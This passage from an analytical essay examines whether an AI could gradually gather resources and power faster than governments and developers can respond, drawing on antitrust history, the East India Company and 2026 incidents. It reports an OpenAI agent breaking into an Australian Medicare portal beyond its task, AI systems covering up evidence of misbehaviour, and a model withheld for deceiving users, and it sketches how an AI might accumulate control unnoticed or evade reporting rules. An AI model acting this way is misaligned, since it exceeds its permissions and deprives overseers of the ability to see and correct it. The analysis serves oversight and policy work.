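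This is a problem for the accumulation argument, because it starts with an AI that has very little power and many rivals. Bostrom similarly cautions that agents competing with others of similar strength may not find it worthwhile to use their resources to acquire more, and that the strongest version of the thesis concerns an AI with no serious rivals.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about such things that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goals. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments do not show that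 AI systems will be like this.

As partial evidence, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A chat answer is weak evidence of how a system would behave over months with a budget and a difficult target, so the bank example is the stronger part of the objection.

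Gradual accumulation avoids some of this objection because most of its steps resemble earning a salary, which Thorstad is happy to do, and none resembles robbing a bank. An AI with ordinary scruples could take thousands of such steps. The objection applies more strongly when people ask the AI to give up what it has gathered. An AI that owned a tenth of the world's wealth and handed it over on request would have caused a serious political problem, but people could still solve it. The first premise is therefore plausible as a claim about gathering resources, but the usefulness of resources does not settle whether an AI would fight to keep them.

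### Would people let the small steps pass?

Standard Oil's 223 acquisitions and the hundreds of small technology deals that nobody had to report show that a long series of modest steps can go mostly unopposed. Jedlička nevertheless thinks that gradual scenarios leave out how societies behave. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people don't organise against the disaster as it approaches. Jedlička instead expects movements, counter-movements and open conflict. These might begin before the technology arrives, because people also react to what they expect AI to do.

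The antitrust record partly supports Jedlička. Standard Oil and Bell both met early opposition, but each kept the businesses it had already bought and went on growing. An AI that was visibly gathering power would probably meet opposition too, but its opponents might win a concession that left most of that power in place.

### How long a response can take

If an AI's resources double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a delay of *L* months. Suppose people notice the AI when it holds a share *k* of the world's resources, and it can resist any response once its share reaches *K*. If its share doubles at the same rate, the response must take effect within

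*d* × log₂(*K*/*k*)

months. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two shares. Going from 0.01 percent to 10 percent is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That takes 7.5 years if each doubling takes nine months, and ten months if each takes one month.

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so 0.01 percent of it is over $10 billion, the annual revenue of a large company, and 10 percent is over $10 trillion, about a third of the output of the United States.

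The table shows how many months people would have before the AI reached 10 percent.

| Share when people notice | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 20 | 7 |
| 1% | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 5% | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The Microsoft case took 75 months from Netscape's complaint to the approval of the settlement. A response that took this long would come in time in only one of these twelve situations, the one where people notice the AI when its share is 0.01 percent and the share doubles every nine months. Even with notice that early, the response would come too late if the share doubled faster than about every 7.5 months.

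Institutions that notice the AI at a tenth of the size gain only 3.3 doublings in which to respond. That is 30 months at the slowest growth rate in the table but just over three months at the fastest.

Nobody knows the right value of *K*. A reader's comment on the post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests an upper bound, since an AI with more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. An AI that was good at persuasion might need much less.

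### Why a share cannot keep doubling

An AI that started with 0.01 percent of the world's resources would have 82 percent after 13 doublings. A fourteenth would take it to 164 percent, which is impossible. Its growth would have to slow well before then, because less and less would remain to gain.

A more realistic calculation doubles the ratio between the AI's resources and everyone else's. The AI's share of all resources still takes about ten doublings to grow from 0.01 to 10 percent, so the simple formula works well up to that point. Growing from 10 to 50 percent takes another 3.2 doublings, and growing from 50 to 90 percent takes 3.2 more.

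This ratio also depends on how fast everyone else is growing, so fast growth by an AI is most dangerous when others cannot share in it. If the AI's resources double every 9 months and everyone else's double every 12, the ratio doubles only every 36 months, because 1/9 − 1/12 = 1/36. The AI would then need about 30 years instead of 7.5 to reach 10 percent. If the AI's resources doubled every month and everyone else's still doubled every 12, the AI would reach 10 percent only about a month later than if everyone else's resources stayed constant.

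Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, changed his mind over a similar point. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the world during the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in the faster future. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over.

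Kokotajlo later wrote in the *Review* that this argument was wrong. Suppose the leading project has made 30 discoveries that its rival has not. If the rival makes 10 discoveries a year, it is three years behind. If faster progress lets it make 100 a year, the gap shrinks to less than four months. The leader can keep its three-year lead only by making discoveries much faster than its rival, which is hard when most discoveries are public and help both. Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably have enough of an advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the relevant research when the rapid progress began.

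Past companies are a poor guide to how fast an AI would have to grow for this argument to hold. Standard Oil's share of American refining capacity rose from 10 percent in 1870 to 90 percent by 1880, so the ratio of its capacity to everyone else's doubled about every 19 months. If an AI grew at that rate relative to the rest of the world economy, its share would take about 16 years to rise from 0.01 to 10 percent. But Standard took over a single industry, in which refineries cost little to build. Matching its pace across the whole economy would be far more remarkable, since none of the companies in this history came close to growing that fast relative to the whole economy.

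Institutions may also respond faster. Europe's advance rules shortened the second case over Google's search results by about two thirds, though a response shortened that much would still not keep up with an AI that doubled its share every month. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of society's ability to control them. It notes that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

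### Market power is not power over a state

Market power lets a company raise prices but not ignore a court order. No company that lost an antitrust case went on to overpower the government that sued it. Standard Oil split up when the Supreme Court ordered it to, and in 1918 the government took over Bell's telephones within weeks.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the antitrust cases are evidence about the formula's *L*, the length of the delay, but none of the companies came close to *K*. The delays cost customers money and probably prevented some inventions, but the government never lost its ability to act, so it could still break up a company thirty or sixty years late. The claim that a late response eventually stops working needs other evidence.

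Kokotajlo answers that an AI company would not have to fight a government. He imagines the company taking control of one through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AI had taken control of the company. The Defense Department helped Bell get its 1956 settlement, which is a mild example of such influence. But Bell influenced a decision about itself, not the government as a whole, and the Justice Department sued it again in 1974.

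### The East India Company

At least one company defeated states. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for about 150 years it mostly bought and sold goods from fortified trading posts. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its soldiers beat the ruler of Bengal, who had roughly 50,000. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, had conspired with the company and kept his troops out of the battle, and the company then put him on the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and it spent the money on a larger army and more wars.

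The East India Company's directors in London had no plan to conquer India and often complained about the cost of their officers' wars. The company's early steps also had ordinary commercial reasons, such as the need to guard valuable warehouses. Its rise is much closer to the accumulation argument than anything in the history of antitrust.

The British Parliament was slow to respond. It first regulated the East India Company's rule in 1773, sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey, when a severe famine had struck Bengal and the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. In 1784, Parliament put the company's political decisions under a government board. It ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion and 101 years after Plassey.

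Bengal's rulers could no longer stop the company after 1757. Mir Jafar's successor, Mir Qasim, tried to limit its privileges, went to war with it and lost in 1764, even with the help of the emperor and a neighbouring ruler. Britain could still control the company even when its army had grown to well over 100,000 men, because the company needed Parliament to renew its charter and relied on British loans and the British navy. How powerful a company must be to resist a government therefore depends on which government it is and what the company still needs from it.

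The East India Company's case shows that the last premise can be true of a company, even one with far fewer soldiers than its opponent. It doesn't show that this is easy, because the Company had armed men and a powerful state behind it from early on and conquered Bengal while the Mughal Empire was falling apart.

### Was antitrust slow because the harm was mild?

Antitrust cases may also be a poor guide to how quickly governments can act. Kerosene was cheap and Microsoft's browser was free, so nobody had to act quickly. Governments move much faster when the harm is sudden and obvious. In March 1933, with banks failing across the United States, Congress passed an emergency banking law on the day it was introduced, five days after President Franklin Roosevelt took office. On September 11, 2001, within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, American officials ordered all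 civilian aircraft to land. Responses this fast would come in time in every situation in the table above.

Whether an AI's growth looked like an emergency would therefore affect how quickly institutions responded. The Boeing 737 MAX's problems did not look like one at first. After a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, regulators let the aircraft keep flying while investigators looked for the cause. American officials grounded it within three days of a second crash on March 10, 2019. Most of the four and a half months between the first crash and the grounding passed before the pattern was clear.

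Christiano worries that if engineers quickly fix every small failure, people may never see a medium-sized one that would justify drastic and expensive measures. Officials would have little reason to use emergency powers against an AI that earned its money lawfully and caused no accidents. They would probably handle it through ordinary investigations and lawsuits, and the antitrust record is a much better guide to how long those take than past responses to accidents.

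## Whether an AI would be noticed and stopped sooner than a company

An AI that gathered resources might be harder to notice than a company, because it would not need customers or shareholders. It might also be much easier to stop, because it has no legal rights and runs on machines that somebody else owns. Nobody has reported an AI accumulating power of its own, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 tests only parts of this comparison.

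### What outsiders could see

A company that dominates its market leaves plenty of evidence. Customers see its prices, analysts estimate its market share, and the rivals it hurts complain to newspapers and legislators. Standard Oil hid many of its purchases, but its competitors still suspected that it paid less for freight.

An AI could gain control of resources inside a company without outsiders measuring it. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips. Its researchers decide how to use 95,000 of them, and an AI that plans experiments decides how to use the other 5,000. Two years later, the AI decides how to use 80,000. The company's chips, revenue and market share may be unchanged, so a competition authority would see no difference. Rivals would not complain either, because the AI gained control from the company's own staff.

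Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most capable systems internally first and perhaps never to sell some of them. Outsiders can test a system that is on sale, but not one that only employees use. In one of their examples, a company asks an AI to improve its AI research. The AI cuts costs, so the company gives it harder projects, more resources and more independence, all of which is ordinary management. If the AI's aims differ from the company's, it then has more means to pursue them and a reason to hide the difference. This last step is speculative, though researchers have seen clumsy versions of such deception in controlled tests.

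Investigators outside the developer might not know whose AI had done what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the change. Money is easier to trace, since banks must already identify their customers. An AI would need a person or a company to hold an account for it, though the account holder might not know the account's whole purpose.

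### Existing alarm and better records

Public alarm about Microsoft and Google came years after they became dominant, but many people are already worried about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 risks. They gave it a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and the category mostly concerns people and organisations that gain power through AI.

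The notice delay for AI could therefore be negative, as it was for Bell. But the 1913 complaints about Bell named the company and described its purchases, whereas officials cannot tell from general concern about AI which system to investigate.

An AI's work can also leave a fuller record than a company's, because a developer can store every instruction an AI receives and every action it takes, while executives can agree on a plan without writing it down. These logs help only if someone reads them and the AI cannot tamper with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat their logging tools as critical to security. That month it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI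 uses to monitor its internal agents and had found a number of new weaknesses.

### A breach that took 83 days to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

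| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | September 15 | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | About September 19 | 92 |
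| Agency first asks OpenAI for details | September 22 | 95 |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The evidence had existed since June, but the company took almost eight weeks to find it. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the government, explaining that it wanted to give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

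Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later. A victim that knows it has been attacked can report it, much as injured rivals did in the antitrust cases. If an AI gathered resources lawfully, there might be no victim to report it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, the first 54 days could shrink to hours for a similar break-in. But a break-in is easy to recognise once someone reads the log, whereas thousands of lawful transactions might each look fine. The agent also broke in to get data for its task, and OpenAI found no sign that it kept its access. Still, the case shows how slowly news of an AI's misconduct can reach a government, even when the misconduct is undisputed. An AI whose resources doubled every month would have grown more than sixfold in 83 days.

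New reporting laws would shorten part of this delay. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it since January 2026. From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, California's deadline would have moved its report from day 83 to day 69, and New York's to day 57. Neither law would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

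This calculation is only an illustration, because the two laws require reports to American state officials and the Medicare breach might not have qualified. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and an AI deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer would not have to report an AI that only earned a great deal of money.

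### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Outsiders can learn much more if a developer lets them in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

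When models improve twice as fast, officials who take six months to respond face as much change as officials who took a year did before.

The public cannot check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger, but a company could say the same of almost any evidence of rapid progress. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

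The assessment also revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models,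 not on what it had seen from current ones.

METR measured how quickly models were improving, not how much any model controlled. Its assessment suggests that outsiders can find out within a few months what is happening inside a laboratory if the company agrees, but everyone else has to trust the outsiders' judgement.

### Whether anyone would switch it off

The action delay could be very short for an AI. It cannot own property or hire lawyers, and it has no right to a hearing. Its developer can cut off its access or shut it down without going to court. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI itself decided to block live internet access in the research environments involved. In September it also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model tended to deceive users.

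A developer that wanted to keep its AI running would be a much bigger obstacle. The developer owns the computers and can hire lawyers, demand evidence and appeal, as Google has done. The developer's legal rights could therefore protect an AI that has none of its own.

The owner may also have less reason than everyone else to act. Suppose an AI earns its owner $20 million a day, and staff see a 1 percent chance that it is hiding something dangerous. Finding out would require a ten-day pause, which would cost $200 million. The worst outcome would destroy the owner, a company worth $10 billion, so the expected loss to its shareholders is $100 million. They would do better financially to keep the AI running. If the same outcome would cost the world $1 trillion, the expected loss to everyone is $10 billion, and the pause is worth its cost.

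An AI is harder to pause once people depend on it. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. A developer in that position could still switch its AI off, but much of its engineering would stop too. If hospitals and banks relied on the same AI, their customers would also want it switched back on.

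Competition gives developers another reason to carry on. In the same June report, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too, because stopping alone would just change who was in the lead. It went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. No incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment.

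The delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably partly because smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can yet check it against what happened. Anthropic's decision shows that a company will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. Shutting off an AI that its business depended on would cost far more than starting a training run late, so a company willing to delay a run might still not do it.

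Governments may have reasons to protect an AI. The Defense Department shielded Bell because it needed the company's laboratories. Officials who relied on an AI for defence, or feared that another country had a better one, might protect it too.

### How quickly a state can act

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can act against a company without first winning in court. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic had to sue after the government had already acted, whereas a company in an antitrust case usually carries on as before until the government wins.

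A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a court in California had ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation under a different law. That court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Fast action can therefore be unlawful, and courts may take months to rule that it is.

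The dispute is little evidence of whether a government would restrain a powerful AI. The designation did not stop Anthropic from training models, and the government wanted fewer limits on its own use of them. The appeals court also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, though a developer needs that kind of control to shut down an AI that misbehaves.

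An order to stop the AI also has to reach every computer it runs on. If those computers all belong to one developer in one country, a single order could be enough. If they are spread over several countries, the governments of those countries would have to cooperate, and the slowest government would determine the delay.

### Proposals for earlier triggers

Existing rules tend to apply late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey which found that most AI regulation concentrates on deployment, operation and monitoring, after developers have made the main design choices. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that the word "deploy" could often cover use inside a company. Regulators might therefore be able to act without a new law, but a developer could challenge that reading in court for years.

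One way to start earlier is a compute threshold, which applies special rules to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of calculation. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Officials can apply such a test before any harm occurs, much as merger law lets them act while a threat to competition is still developing. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that was just at the threshold, and the law would not cover it. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would also bring in smaller developers.

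Training compute is also a poor measure of accumulation, because it indicates what a model might be able to do rather than what it controls. A more direct rule would require a report when an AI allocates more than 10 percent of its developer's computing power. The AI in the earlier example would cross that line at 10,000 chips, long before it reached 80,000. The rule would apply to the total, so an AI could not avoid it by gaining a few chips at a time. But a company could evade the rule by having an employee approve every recommendation without really examining it, and then reporting that people were making the decisions.

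Ownership disclosure would help officials find resources that an AI holds outside its developer. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate linking it to those owners. Officials could then add up what each owner's AI systems held, as investigators once did with Standard Oil's affiliates. Arbel and colleagues think few people would adopt this voluntarily, so they want the law to require it. Even then, an AI could avoid registration by working through someone willing to sign for it.

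These corporations could also slow a response, because they could hold property and go to court in their own names. That would give an AI's operations some of the legal protection that companies have. Arbel and colleagues accept this because an AI with assets to lose would have a reason to obey the law. That argument is weaker for an AI that is close to being able to stop a court from taking its assets.

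Outside audits can find problems that a company's own report leaves out. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But developers have set the terms of these reviews. When METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Opus 5.5, it had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This should make it harder for a company to refuse a review, but an AI could still grow a lot in the year between audits. If its resources doubled every nine months, they would grow 2.5-fold in that time. An AI that started very small and doubled its resources every month could grow about 4,000-fold.

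These proposals mainly shorten the notice delay. Earlier notice would have done little about Bell, which officials were already investigating 61 years before the decisive suit. To shorten the action delay, someone has to decide in advance what happens when an AI exceeds a set limit. Stix and colleagues suggest that each developer set up a board to supervise internal use of its AI, share information about its most capable systems with government agencies, and agree on emergency plans with them. Such a plan could require the developer to pause an AI before investigating it.

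Pausing an AI by mistake would usually be much easier to correct than breaking up a company by mistake, because a developer can restart the AI after a week. Early action is therefore easier to justify against an AI than against a company, at least while few people depend on the AI. Once hospitals and banks rely on it, even a short pause could cause serious harm. Before then, developers could rehearse pauses to find out which services fail when the AI stops.
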